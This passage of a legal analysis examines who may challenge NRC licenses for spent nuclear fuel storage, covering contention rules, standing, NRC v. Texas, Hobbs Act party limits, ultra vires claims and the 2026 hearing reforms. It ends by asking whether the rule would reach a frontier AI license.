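People with environmental objections must base their contentions on the applicant's environmental report, because contentions are due before the NRC drafts its own environmental impact statement (EIS). In the ISP case, the hearing notice came out in 2018 and the draft EIS in May 2020, so anyone who waited for the agency's analysis before deciding whether to object missed the deadline by well over a year.

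Someone who misses the deadline can still file, but only for good cause, which the NRC defines narrowly. The petitioner must show that the information behind the new contention was not available before, that it differs materially from what was available, and that the petitioner acted promptly once it appeared. A draft EIS that repeats the applicant's report does not meet this test. If the board has already closed the proceeding, the petitioner must also persuade it to reopen the record, which normally requires a significant safety or environmental issue that would probably have changed the result. As Texas's critics point out, the state could have asked to intervene after the deadline, but it would have needed a contention based on new information.

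### Standing and distance

The NRC borrows the federal courts' test for standing. A petitioner must describe its interest and explain how the license could harm it, and the harm must be one the agency could prevent by refusing the license or attaching conditions. An organization can rely on its members' interests if it identifies at least one member who has standing and has authorized it to act. A court that later hears the dispute applies its own test and isn't bound by the NRC's.

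The NRC often accepts that a person lives near a site in place of detailed proof that they could be harmed. When a company wants to build or run a reactor, the NRC presumes that people who live within about 50 miles have standing, since a serious accident could reach them. There is no fixed radius for a spent fuel store, so the board considers what the site would hold and whether an accident there could plainly harm someone at the petitioner's distance. A rancher next to the fence can easily show standing, while a resident of a city two counties away may have to explain exactly how radiation would reach them.

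A challenger can also get standing from property or business interests, not just from living nearby. This helps a company like Fasken, which raises cattle and produces oil and gas across a large area.

### What a contention must contain

Section 2.309 sets out six requirements that every contention must meet:

1. It must state the specific issue of law or fact that the petitioner wants to raise.
2. It must briefly explain the basis for raising it.
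3. The issue must fall within the scope of the proceeding, which the hearing notice defines.
4. The issue must be material, meaning that it bears on a finding the NRC has to make before it can grant the license.
5. The petitioner must summarize the facts or expert opinions that support its position and point to the documents it relies on.
6. The petitioner must show a genuine dispute with the applicant. That means citing the parts of the application it thinks are wrong and saying why, or identifying information that the law requires and the application omits.

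(A seventh requirement applies only at a late stage of certain reactor licenses.)

At this stage, a petitioner must show that its claim has enough support to justify a hearing, though it does not have to prove the claim. Suppose a landowner writes that the casks might leak into an aquifer. This is a serious concern about a subject the NRC must consider, but the statement alone is not a contention. The landowner would also have to cite the pages on groundwater in the application, identify the mistaken assumption, and support the claim with data or a hydrologist's opinion. The Commission has described the rule as "strict by design". It tightened the requirements in 1989 because boards had been holding hearings on claims with little support.

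Another NRC rule, section 2.335, bars anyone from using a licensing hearing to challenge an NRC regulation unless the agency grants a waiver for special circumstances. An issue that the NRC has settled by rule for all plants therefore largely cannot be contested in a hearing on one plant, which gives the agency's general findings a good deal of weight. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's use of a generic environmental analysis of severe accidents when it renews reactor licenses (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

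Texas and Fasken later argued in the Fifth Circuit that the NRC has no power to license private storage away from reactors. The agency claimed that power in its 1980 regulations, so if either of them had offered the argument as a contention, the board would probably have refused it under Section 2.335 as an attack on the regulations. Offering it would still have been useful, because a court of appeals could have reviewed the refusal.

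### States and local governments

A state that wants to be a party has to meet almost the same test as anyone else. Section 2.309 requires states, local governments and federally recognized tribes to file a petition with at least one admissible contention. Their main advantage is that they need not demonstrate standing when a reactor, or one of certain other nuclear plants, would be located within their borders. The exemption's wording does not cover a spent fuel storage facility, but Texas would have had little trouble showing an interest in one within the state.

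The NRC also offers governments a lesser role. Under section 2.315, a state that the board has not admitted as a party may still take part in a hearing. It can introduce evidence, question witnesses where the parties may do so, and ask the Commission to review the board's decision on the contentions it addressed. The Atomic Energy Act guarantees states some of these rights, including the chance to offer evidence and advise the agency without taking a position for or against the license.

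This role very probably does not make a state a party under the Hobbs Act. The regulation describes it as something for governments "not admitted as a party," and Justice Kavanaugh's definition covers only the applicant and successful intervenors. A state could argue that a participant who calls witnesses and files appeals is a party in substance, but *NRC v. Texas* leaves little room for that argument in a licensing case. The role was also no use against ISP, because it requires a hearing on someone else's contention, and the NRC never held one on the merits of an outsider's objection to the Texas site.

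Private citizens have an even smaller role. The board may let them make a short statement, but the statement is not evidence and does not make them parties either.

### Fasken and the other petitioners

The licensing board ruled on the petitions against ISP in August 2019, in a decision that lawyers cite as 90 N.R.C. 31.

One objection concerned who would own the fuel. ISP's application allowed for two kinds of customer, the DOE and the utilities that own the fuel now. In September 2018 Beyond Nuclear and Fasken separately asked the NRC to dismiss both ISP's application and Holtec's. They argued that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act does not let the DOE take ownership of the utilities' fuel until a permanent repository is open, so the applicants were proposing something illegal by allowing for DOE ownership. The NRC declined and passed the objection to the licensing boards.

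The objection did badly under the sixth requirement. ISP did not claim that the DOE could lawfully take the fuel under current law, and it could do business with the utilities instead. The two sides agreed on what the law forbade, which left no genuine dispute to hear. There is some force in this, since a hearing exists to settle disagreements. But the opponents' real complaint was that the agency was licensing a plan whose most likely customer could not legally sign up, and the contention rule gave them no way to pursue it. (This was an objection about who may own the fuel. It did not challenge the NRC's power to license a private site, which is why Kavanaugh could write that Fasken's petition never raised that question.)

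Fasken also raised concerns about contamination and endangered species. Both subjects are plainly material, because the NRC must assess a site's safety and its environmental effects. But to turn these concerns into contentions, Fasken had to address what ISP had written about them and show where the analysis was wrong. The board decided that Fasken had not met this requirement.

The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, got further than anyone else. The board admitted one of its contentions, which objected that ISP's environmental report relied on publicly unavailable studies of two lizard species. ISP then supplied the missing material, and the board dismissed the contention as moot. With no outsider's contention remaining, the board closed the proceeding.

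An applicant can defeat any contention about missing information by adding the information. The opponent then has to find fault with the new material and start again under the stricter rules for late filings. The public gets a more complete application, but the opponent loses the hearing because the applicant has fixed the omission it pointed out.

The NRC's forecasts suggest that the result in the ISP case was not typical. The agency expects outsiders to request hearings in about 15 proceedings a year and to grant the requests in about 60 percent of them, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed 2026), a newsletter for investors. About a third would reach an evidentiary hearing, at which the board takes evidence on a contention. The process is not a sham if the agency expects to admit most challengers, but the forecasts cover all kinds of license, so they are weak evidence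 of how it treats opponents of waste storage.

### "Shall admit any such person"

As Fasken stressed, the Atomic Energy Act does not mention contentions. Section 2239 requires only that a person seeking admission have an affected interest, and the NRC added the contention requirement by regulation.

The agency has long argued that the statute allows this. In a notice about license transfers, the NRC wrote that the act gives it the flexibility to design procedures that are fair and still move quickly. Congress did not define "hearing" in section 2239. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, once believed that the act required formal, trial-like hearings in every case. The prevailing view now is that informal hearings are enough for nearly everything except uranium enrichment plants, according to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).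 The First Circuit upheld the less formal procedures of the 2004 rule when opponents challenged them.

The main decision on the contention test is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, which the D.C. Circuit issued in 1990. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, challenged a stricter rule from 1989. Before that rule, a petitioner had to explain the basis of a contention with reasonable specificity. The new rule also required supporting facts or expert opinion, and a genuine dispute. The group objected that petitioners would have to produce evidence before they had any right to obtain documents from the other side, and before the NRC's staff had published its safety and environmental findings. It argued that an affected person could lose the hearing Congress had promised by asking for it too early in the agency's review.

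The court upheld the rule, holding that section 2239 does not prevent the NRC from requiring people to show that they have a specific, supported issue to argue. It deferred in part to the agency's reading of an unclear statute, as courts then did under the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*.

Because the 1990 challenge was to the rule on its face, the judges needed to find only that the NRC could apply it lawfully in some cases, and they did not approve every future use of it. They also left in place a limit from a 1984 decision in another case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Under that decision, the NRC may not bar everyone from raising at a hearing an issue that the agency itself considers material to the license. The court did not consider in 1990 whether a person who fails the contention test also loses the right to challenge the license in court. The Hobbs Act has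 that effect, so failing the test has much more serious consequences than the judges assumed.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means and may not accept an agency's reading merely because the text is unclear and the reading is reasonable. An opponent of a license could therefore argue that "shall admit any such person" should be read literally, and that the 1990 court reached the wrong answer because it deferred to the NRC.

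The argument is respectable but faces several obstacles. The Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier rulings upholding particular agency actions remain precedent, and that reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overrule them. The contention requirement is older than *Chevron*. In *BPI v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that section 2239 gives nobody an automatic right to intervene and that the agency may require petitioners to specify their contentions first. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told lower courts not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those Congress requires, and said that people who intervene in nuclear licensing must make their participation "meaningful". The Court has also let other agencies refuse a hearing that a statute promises when the person requesting it raises no real issue of fact, as it did in 1973 for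 drug manufacturers seeking hearings before the Food and Drug Administration.

These precedents support requiring contentions more strongly than they support the strict version of that requirement. When Congress promised a "hearing", it plausibly expected people to say what they wanted heard. The word is harder to read as requiring them to supply expert support within weeks of a notice and before the agency has finished its own analysis. If a court cut the rule back, it would most likely cut the 1989 additions.

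The choice of court would also matter, because a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit must follow the 1990 decision and other circuits need not. The Hobbs Act lets challengers sue in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they live or have their main office. A rejected petitioner from Texas could therefore raise the question in the Fifth Circuit, which has shown little sympathy for the NRC. Nobody appears to have brought such a challenge since the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2025.

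### The hearing rules after 2025

While the courts were settling who may sue, the NRC rewrote much of its hearing process. Congress had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which allowed the agency 25 months to decide on certain new reactors. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running.

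The NRC (2025) began with modest changes. On November 26, 2025, it rescinded several procedural rules, including some on hearing management and formal adjudications, which it said conflicted with or duplicated statutes. The repeal took effect the same day, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). Another rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on May 15, 2026. It covers the hearings that the agency must hold on some reactor applications even if nobody objects, so it does not affect whom the NRC admits.

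The larger reform began on March 3, 2026, when the NRC proposed to finish most contested cases within 8 to 14 months, and some sooner. Its existing schedules were not binding, and boards sometimes overran them substantially. The main cause of delay was that evidentiary hearings generally did not start until the staff had completed its review, so the NRC proposed to start them as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention.

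Two parts of the proposal would have directly changed how petitioners are admitted. The first would have split the petition in certain proceedings, so that an outsider first filed on standing alone and the board considered contentions only if the outsider had standing. According to Pillsbury's summary, the NRC reasoned that nobody should spend money arguing over the contentions of a petitioner who lacks standing. The second would have made petitioners include more of the merits of their case in their first filing, which would have made admission considerably harder for someone who already struggles to find an expert within 60 days.

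The agency also proposed limits on late contentions. It planned schedules that allowed two full rounds, one for contentions filed by the original deadline and another for those that arise later. After a set date, a new contention would also have to meet the standard for reopening the record. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for it, so an opponent could not delay a license just by filing one.

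The NRC announced the final rule on October 30, 2026, and published it on November 3. It took effect on December 3 and applies to proceedings whose hearing notices appear on or after that date. Older proceedings continue under the previous rules. The new system sorts applications into three tracks, and each hearing notice must now give a date by which the agency expects to finish. Gayed gives these figures:

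| Track | Examples | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion, counted from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors that do not use an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most license renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some increases in a reactor's power output | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The NRC's own announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), gave slightly more cautious timelines of about a year for most cases and roughly six months for the simplest.

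Boards must rule on a hearing request within 30 to 35 days of the petitioner's reply. Once they admit a contention, they have 135 days to decide it on the Standard track and 110 on the Focused track, and they can extend these limits only in "extraordinary circumstances". The hearing must begin immediately after admission unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to seek a ruling without a hearing. Anyone who wants the commissioners to review a decision has 20 days to ask, down from 25. The NRC no longer requires oral hearings by default or requires its staff to compile a hearing file.

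After receiving 33 comment submissions, the agency dropped several of the proposal's harsher provisions, including the split between standing and contentions and the demand for more evidence at the start. It added 10 to 20 days to several decision deadlines, and people without lawyers may still represent themselves. Gayed does not list the proposed limits on late contentions among the dropped provisions.

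The final rule changes the timing of the process but not the tests for standing or for admitting a contention, according to Gayed.

The six requirements are the same, but shorter deadlines make them harder to meet. A contention must be complete when it is filed, with its facts, experts and references to the application. Some challengers now have 45 or 30 days, instead of 60, to read thousands of technical pages and find a qualified witness. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* notes that the shorter deadlines will require more effort earlier in a proceeding. Companies that employ nuclear lawyers can adjust to that more easily than a ranching family or a small county. The change mainly affects challengers on the Focused and Expedited tracks, since the window for challenging the most complex new reactors is still 60 days.

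When a hearing comes earlier, the board may decide a contention before the staff has finished its review, so the opponent cannot always draw on the staff's findings. But the opponent also gets an answer while the applicant can still change its plans.

The NRC estimates that the rule will save $67.4 million between 2026 and 2030, roughly half of it for applicants. In March it had estimated savings of $51.7 million. It also expects total spending on contested cases by all sides to fall from $59.9 million a year to $46.5 million.

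Anyone who wants to challenge the new rule in court has until about the beginning of January 2027, because the Hobbs Act's 60-day limit applies to rules as well as licenses. Challengers must also have been parties to the rulemaking, and under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Reytblatt*, submitting a comment is enough to qualify. Only those who sent in the 33 submissions can therefore sue, and they must show that the rule harms them. They might first challenge the change for uranium enrichment, which the final rule moves from formal hearings to a simpler procedure. In its March proposal, the NRC had described enrichment plants as the exception to the view that informal hearings satisfy the Atomic Energy Act.

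## Other ways into court: appealing the exclusion, claiming the agency had no power, or waiting for a later case

An outsider whom the NRC refuses to admit as a party cannot challenge the license, but can ask a court to review the refusal. Texas and Fasken also tried to avoid the party requirement by arguing that the NRC had no power to grant the license. Two days after ruling against them, the Supreme Court decided another Hobbs Act case. Under that decision, some people can contest an agency's reading of a statute years later in a different kind of lawsuit.

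### Appealing the exclusion

The courts of appeals treat a refusal of intervention as a final order that they can review under the Hobbs Act. Only parties may sue under that act, but Rao (2024), in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, relied on a 1960 decision under which a would-be intervenor is a party "in a limited sense", to the part of the proceeding that deals with its own request. It can therefore challenge the order denying intervention, but not the license.

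Judge Neomi Rao wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion on Holtec's license for a site in New Mexico, where the NRC had turned away every opponent who appealed. An opponent turned away by the NRC has 60 days to go to court and needs standing. It must also normally have taken its objection from the licensing board to the Commission first. The New Mexico petitioners established standing with affidavits from members and employees who lived or worked a few miles from the site and feared radiation and falling property values.

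The appeal can take years. The NRC asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the New Mexico case until the licensing proceeding ended, because nobody would need to intervene if the agency denied the license. The court agreed in October 2020 and resumed the case only after the NRC granted the license in May 2023. The court ruled in August 2024, more than four years after the Commission first rejected some of the petitioners.

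Winning such an appeal admits the opponent to the proceeding but does not cancel the license. In a footnote to the Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a person can become a party "following a reviewing court's decision". The NRC would then have to hear the contention, and the new party could challenge the final licensing decision. Kavanaugh did not explain what happens to a license the NRC has issued in the meantime, or how the new party could meet a 60-day deadline that has already passed. A sensible answer, found in the D.C. Circuit's 1976 decision about the Interstate Commerce Commission, is to vacate the order and make the agency decide again. The new party would then have 60 days from the new order to challenge it.

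How closely a court reviews the NRC's refusal to hear an objection depends on the kind of objection. If the NRC rejected a contention because it raised no genuine dispute of fact, the judges ask only whether the agency's reasoning was sound. The Sierra Club and its allies lost under that standard in the New Mexico case. They cited a 2018 Stanford University report to argue that Holtec had understated the risk of earthquakes. The NRC replied that the report identified no earthquakes near the site more recent than those in the 2016 federal survey Holtec had used, and that neither document contradicted Holtec's claim that nearby faults had been inactive for 1.6 million years. Rao found this reasonable. But if the objection is a point of law, the judges decide for themselves whether the petitioner has raised a genuine dispute.

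### What Fasken did not argue

In *Don't Waste Michigan v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit disposed of all the appeals by the Texas site's rejected opponents in a five-page unpublished decision.

The judges agreed with the NRC that Beyond Nuclear's objection to DOE ownership of the fuel raised no genuine dispute, since ISP could also store privately owned fuel. The group had a better version of the argument, that merely mentioning the DOE as a customer made the application unlawful, but it first raised this orally before the licensing board and never added it to its written contention. The environmental groups had challenged ISP's environmental report, which the judges found adequate.

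These opponents had also petitioned directly against the license after the NRC issued it. The judges dismissed Beyond Nuclear's petition because the group had never become a party. The Supreme Court applied the same rule to Texas and Fasken two years later. The judges dismissed the environmental groups' petitions because the groups had waited until their reply brief to explain why the court had jurisdiction.

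The D.C. Circuit rejected Fasken's appeal in one paragraph. Fasken had contested the NRC's refusal to accept a new contention that it filed late and the NRC's refusal to reopen the record. The court held that Fasken had not shown good cause for the late filing, so it also could not meet the stricter test for reopening the record.

Fasken therefore asked the D.C. Circuit for much less than it could have. It did not question the NRC's power to license private storage away from reactors or argue that the contention requirement conflicts with section 2239. A three-judge panel would have rejected that argument because the court had upheld the requirement in 1990, but Fasken could then have taken it to the full court or the Supreme Court.

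Fasken did not challenge the contention requirement until the Fifth Circuit case, and the Supreme Court held that this was too late. A collateral attack is an attempt to undo a judgment through a separate lawsuit, and courts seldom allow one. Kavanaugh wrote that Fasken could not get "a second bite at the apple" on intervention. The bar covers both the arguments Fasken made in its first appeal and those it could have made.

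Kavanaugh described the 2023 judgment as a decision that Fasken was not entitled to intervene. Justice Gorsuch noted, more exactly, that the judges had ruled only on the late contention and the motion to reopen. The difference doesn't help Fasken, because any earlier NRC refusals it left out of its appeal became final when the time to challenge them ran out.

There is a good reason for the bar. The Hobbs Act gives challengers a choice of courts, so without the bar an opponent who lost in the D.C. Circuit could try again in its home circuit. Applying it to Fasken is still somewhat harsh, because Fifth Circuit precedent at the time let someone who claimed that an agency had exceeded its powers sue without having been a party to the agency's proceeding. Fasken therefore had less reason to rely entirely on its D.C. Circuit appeal.

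### Raising a point of law through a contention

Unlike Texas and Fasken, the Sierra Club and its allies questioned the NRC's authority before the agency itself, in a contention in the New Mexico proceeding. The licensing board rejected the contention, relying on *Bullcreek*, the D.C. Circuit's 2004 decision.

A court reviewing that rejection would have had to consider the legal question for itself. But NRC rules require a party to seek the Commission's review before going to court, and the groups had not done so for this contention, as their lawyer conceded at oral argument. The D.C. Circuit can excuse such a failure, but the groups' briefs did not ask it to, and Rao declined to consider the claim.

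The court did rule on Beyond Nuclear's narrower objection, which was about DOE ownership of the fuel. Rao rejected it because Holtec could store privately owned fuel, and she cited *Bullcreek* for the NRC's power to license such storage. The court therefore addressed the agency's authority only by repeating a precedent that a three-judge panel had to follow.

An opponent who appeals their exclusion can thus bring a purely legal objection before a court, if they first write it into a contention and take it to the Commission, then argue it again on appeal. Winning on such a point could gain them much more than a hearing, because the licensing board would have little left to decide if the court held that the NRC had no power to license the site.

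This largely answers the complaint that nobody can now challenge the NRC's authority. A Texas landowner facing a similar application could make the argument in a contention, lose before the agency, and appeal to the Fifth Circuit. That court does not have to follow *Bullcreek*, and one of its panels has already disagreed with that decision. Remarks by six Supreme Court justices in the NRC's favor would still count against the landowner's argument.

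### Claiming the agency had no power

An ultra vires claim relies on the courts' traditional authority to stop officials who act entirely beyond their powers, rather than on a statute granting a right to sue. Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action* calls the phrase "nonstatutory ultra vires review" enigmatic, but the practice is older than the statutes that now govern most challenges to agencies.

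These claims mattered most before Congress passed the APA, when people harmed by an agency often had no statute to sue under. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Postmaster General had stopped mail delivery to a Missouri school that taught healing through the mind, on the ground that the school was a fraud. The Supreme Court ruled for the school, holding that courts can grant relief when an official's action is "unauthorized by any law" and violates an individual's rights.

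The APA made such claims less necessary but left some gaps. One appeared in *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). The National Labor Relations Board, which organizes union elections, had put professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers without letting the professionals vote on it, which the labor statute expressly forbade. Neither the APA nor the labor statute allowed review because the order was only a preliminary step, but the Supreme Court let the professionals' representative sue.

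The justices later kept this exception narrow. In decisions from 1964 and 1965, they held that the agency must have acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a "specific prohibition" in a statute, so getting the law wrong is not enough by itself. In 1991, they added that the exception is unavailable if a statute already gives people a meaningful and adequate chance of review, or rules out every other kind of review.

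The Fifth Circuit had a more generous rule. In a footnote to *American Trucking Associations v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1982), it made an exception for people who had not been parties. They could challenge an order if they argued that the agency had exceeded its power or that the statute behind the order was unconstitutional. The panel that voided ISP's license relied on this footnote. Judge Edith Jones defended the exception in *State of Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit's order declining to rehear the case. She wrote that the court had recognized the exception in two later cases and that the Supreme Court had never overruled it. In her view, it applied only to agencies that defied the limits on their power, not to those that merely made mistakes.

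Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting with three colleagues, dismissed the exception as "atextual dicta in a footnote". He warned that it would invite "spoilers" to bypass the agency's proceeding and disrupt companies' investments. Jones herself counted four other circuits that had rejected similar claims under the Hobbs Act.

Her distinction between exceeding power and making a mistake is hard to maintain, because a lawyer can restate almost any claim that an agency misread its statute as a claim that it exceeded its powers. If anyone who did this could sue without having been a party, the party requirement would block only people who complain about facts or procedure.

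The Supreme Court rejected the Fifth Circuit's approach, and the dissenters did not adopt it either. Kavanaugh gave two independent reasons for rejecting it. The first was that Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. They argued that the NRC's general power to license spent fuel storage did not extend to private sites away from reactors, which fell well short of showing that the agency had violated a specific prohibition.

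This argument is persuasive. The closest thing to a prohibition was the Nuclear Waste Policy Act's disclaimer about such storage. If Gorsuch reads the statutes correctly, the NRC had no permission to grant the license. But a law can fail to authorize something without forbidding it, and a court of appeals had accepted the NRC's position.

Kavanaugh's other reason was that Texas and Fasken had another way into court. They could ask to intervene, and a court would then review the NRC's refusal or, if the NRC admitted them, its final licensing decision. He also found their theory odd because Fasken's lawyer could not cite a case in which an ultra vires claim had started in a court of appeals instead of a trial court. He noted too that Fasken accepted that the Hobbs Act's 60-day limit applied to its claim but denied that the party requirement in the same sentence did.

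Justice Kavanaugh called a claim that an agency acted beyond its power "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of a football game. He was quoting an opinion he wrote in 2009 as a D.C. Circuit judge.

When the Fifth Circuit dismissed the case in September 2025, its description of the Supreme Court's ruling mentioned only the alternative path to court. That summary is incomplete, because someone with no other path would still need to identify a specific prohibition that the agency had violated.

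### Ultra vires claims since the ruling

Courts soon applied this part of the opinion well outside nuclear law, mostly in disputes over President Trump's policies. The earliest example is the D.C. Circuit's *American Foreign Service Association v. Donald Trump* (2025), decided two days after *NRC v. Texas*. The President had ended collective bargaining at the State Department and the Agency for International Development, under a statute that lets him exempt offices engaged in national security work. The diplomats' union won an injunction from a trial judge, who found that the order was probably ultra vires. The D.C. Circuit suspended the injunction while the case continued, citing the "specific prohibition" test and adding that the statute left the decision to the President's discretion.

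In August 2025 the same court turned the test into a checklist. Groups that receive foreign aid grants had sued because the administration was withholding money that Congress had appropriated, including almost $4 billion for global health. In the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), Judge Karen Henderson wrote that an ultra vires claim must meet three conditions:

- No statute expressly rules out review.
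- The challenger has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition.

Henderson added that the error must be so extreme that it nearly deprives the agency of jurisdiction, and that the prohibition must protect the rights of the person suing. The grantees failed the third condition because they could not identify a flat ban. The statute on withholding funds allows it under certain procedures. But she wrote in a footnote that people could still bring ultra vires claims against presidential action if they plausibly alleged that it violated a clear prohibition.

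The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in *Sustainability Institute v. Trump* in January 2026, when it vacated a trial judge's order that the government restore frozen grants. The order had rested partly on ultra vires claims. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the appeals court left open a broader claim that the government had in effect canceled whole programs Congress had required.

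The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit, has done better in its suit over the administration's plan to build a ballroom at the White House. A trial judge found that its ultra vires claim would probably succeed and blocked the work. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*, the government argued on appeal that the Trust had to identify a specific prohibition, and could not win merely by showing that no statute authorized the project. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless affirmed a modified injunction on August 7, 2026, finding in *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026) that Congress had not given the executive branch "unfettered authority" to redesign the White House.

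The government's argument points to an uncertainty in Kavanaugh's opinion about when the strict test from *Kyne* applies. In a brief, ACLU of D.C. (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union of the District of Columbia argues that the test applies only where a statute limits judicial review, and that in other cases a court should ask what the justices asked in 1902, whether any law authorized the action. Some of Kavanaugh's reasoning supports this, because he justified the strict test as a way to stop people from evading statutes like the Hobbs Act. But he also describes the limits on ultra vires claims without restricting them to cases involving such statutes. The ACLU's reading would not have helped Texas or Fasken, because the Hobbs Act limits who can challenge an NRC license.

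### Waiting for a later case

On June 20, 2025, the Supreme Court decided *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corporation*. McLaughlin, a chiropractic practice, had sued McKesson, a health care company, over unwanted fax advertisements. During the lawsuit, the Federal Communications Commission, whose orders also come under the Hobbs Act, announced that the federal junk fax law does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial court thought it had to accept that reading because the Hobbs Act gives the courts of appeals "exclusive jurisdiction" to determine whether the agency's orders are valid. So it ruled against McLaughlin on the online faxes.

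The Supreme Court reversed, 6 to 3, in another opinion by Kavanaugh. He held that a trial court hearing a civil enforcement case must interpret the statute itself, giving the agency's view appropriate respect without being bound by it. The 60-day limit in the Hobbs Act governs direct challenges to an order, and does not require everyone whom an agency's interpretation might someday affect to sue within 60 days or accept it forever. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that a trial court that rejects the agency's interpretation is determining whether the order is valid, and that Congress reserved that decision for the courts of appeals.

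Kavanaugh had taken a similar position in 2019, in an opinion that Fasken quoted to argue against barring challengers from court. Fasken could not benefit from that position because it was asking a court to cancel an order, whereas McLaughlin was already in court over the faxes and asked the judge only to decide what the law meant.

*McLaughlin* is much more useful against an agency's general interpretation than against a license. An interpretation comes up whenever someone sues or faces a penalty under the statute. A license gives one company permission to act, and the federal government, which enforces the Atomic Energy Act, has no reason to sue the company for using it. A neighbor might sue under state law, for example over damage to land, and ISP could answer that it had a federal license. If the neighbor replied that the license was void, ISP would object that the neighbor was directly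 attacking an NRC order, which must be done in a court of appeals within 60 days. *McLaughlin* did not involve a license and does not clearly resolve that objection.

A state might have a better chance. Texas bans storage of this waste, so ISP might ask a court to rule that federal law overrides the ban. Texas could then argue, as the defendant, that federal law never allowed the NRC to license the site. *McLaughlin* would support the trial court in reading the statute for itself. ISP would reply that Texas was using its defense to attack a license it had failed to contest in time. Either side could plausibly win. But the dispute won't arise as long as ISP refuses to build without the state's consent.

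Opponents can also wait for the NRC's next decision about the same site. Each of ISP's seven planned expansions would need a license amendment, and section 2239 lets affected people request a hearing on an amendment. Someone who missed the original deadline could petition then, and appeal if the NRC refused. But the hearing would concern only the expansion, and the original permission to store fuel would remain in place.

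### Who has no way into court

Kavanaugh wrote that entities like Texas and Fasken that seek to intervene "are guaranteed judicial review" of either the refusal to let them intervene or the license itself. This is nearly true for opponents with a legal objection. They can raise it in a contention, and if the NRC rejects it, a court will consider the objection without deferring to the agency. Texas could have raised its objection this way but did not.

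The guarantee is less useful to someone whose objection depends on facts. If the NRC rejects a rancher's contention about groundwater for lack of expert support, and a court finds the rejection reasonable, no court ever considers whether the NRC's own groundwater analysis was sound.

A conditional license may also leave opponents no later chance to object. Holtec's license allows it to store fuel owned by the DOE if Congress ever makes that legal. The NRC refused Beyond Nuclear a hearing on this condition, and the licensing board saw no purpose in offering a new one if the law changed. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Beyond Nuclear complained that it was being denied review both now and later. The claim that it was denied review now is overstated, because Rao had considered the group's legal objection and rejected it. Its concern about later review is stronger, because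 if Congress someday allowed the storage subject to certain requirements, people near the site might have no proceeding in which to argue that Holtec had not met them.

Those who learn of the harm too late are in the worst position. Someone who bought land beside the ISP site in 2023, for example, would have missed both the 2018 deadline for requesting a hearing and the 60-day period for challenging the license, which ended in November 2021. A latecomer can join a licensing proceeding only if it is still open and they show good cause. A court reviewing a refusal may consider only whether the delay was excusable.

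The APA gives challengers more time. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for APA lawsuits starts when the agency's action injures the plaintiff. Under the Hobbs Act, the 60-day limit starts when the agency enters its order, even if the order doesn't harm the challenger until later.

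The new landowner could still ask the NRC to suspend or revoke the license. But as Beyond Nuclear pointed out, courts presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action, so the landowner might never get a court to review the original license.

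## Would the rule apply to a frontier AI license?

The rule in *NRC v. Texas* depends on both the Hobbs Act, which allows a "party" to seek court review, and section 2239, which sets out how to become a party. Neither statute deals with artificial intelligence. If Congress created a license for frontier AI models, the rule would apply only if the new law used similar wording.

A law would put opponents of an AI license in Fasken's position only if it limited court challenges to parties and required outsiders to intervene to become parties. If Congress let only parties sue but let the public take part only by sending in comments, courts would probably treat the commenters as parties, since Justice Kavanaugh accepted that something less than intervention may be enough in rulemakings and some informal adjudications. If Congress copied the NRC's intervention procedure but left out any clause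 on judicial review, an outsider whom the agency refused to admit could still sue under the APA as a person aggrieved.

### The decisions that the Hobbs Act covers

The U.S. Code defines the reach of the Hobbs Act in section 2342 of title 28, which lists particular decisions by particular agencies:

- final orders of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that come under section 402(a) of the Communications Act
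- most final orders of the Secretary of Agriculture under two chapters of farm law, on livestock markets and on the trade in fresh produce
- rules and orders of the Secretary of Transportation and the Federal Maritime Commission under certain shipping and transport laws
- final orders of the Atomic Energy Commission, now the NRC, that come under section 2239
- certain rules and orders of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads
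- final orders in housing discrimination cases under section 812 of the Fair Housing Act
- certain railroad safety decisions

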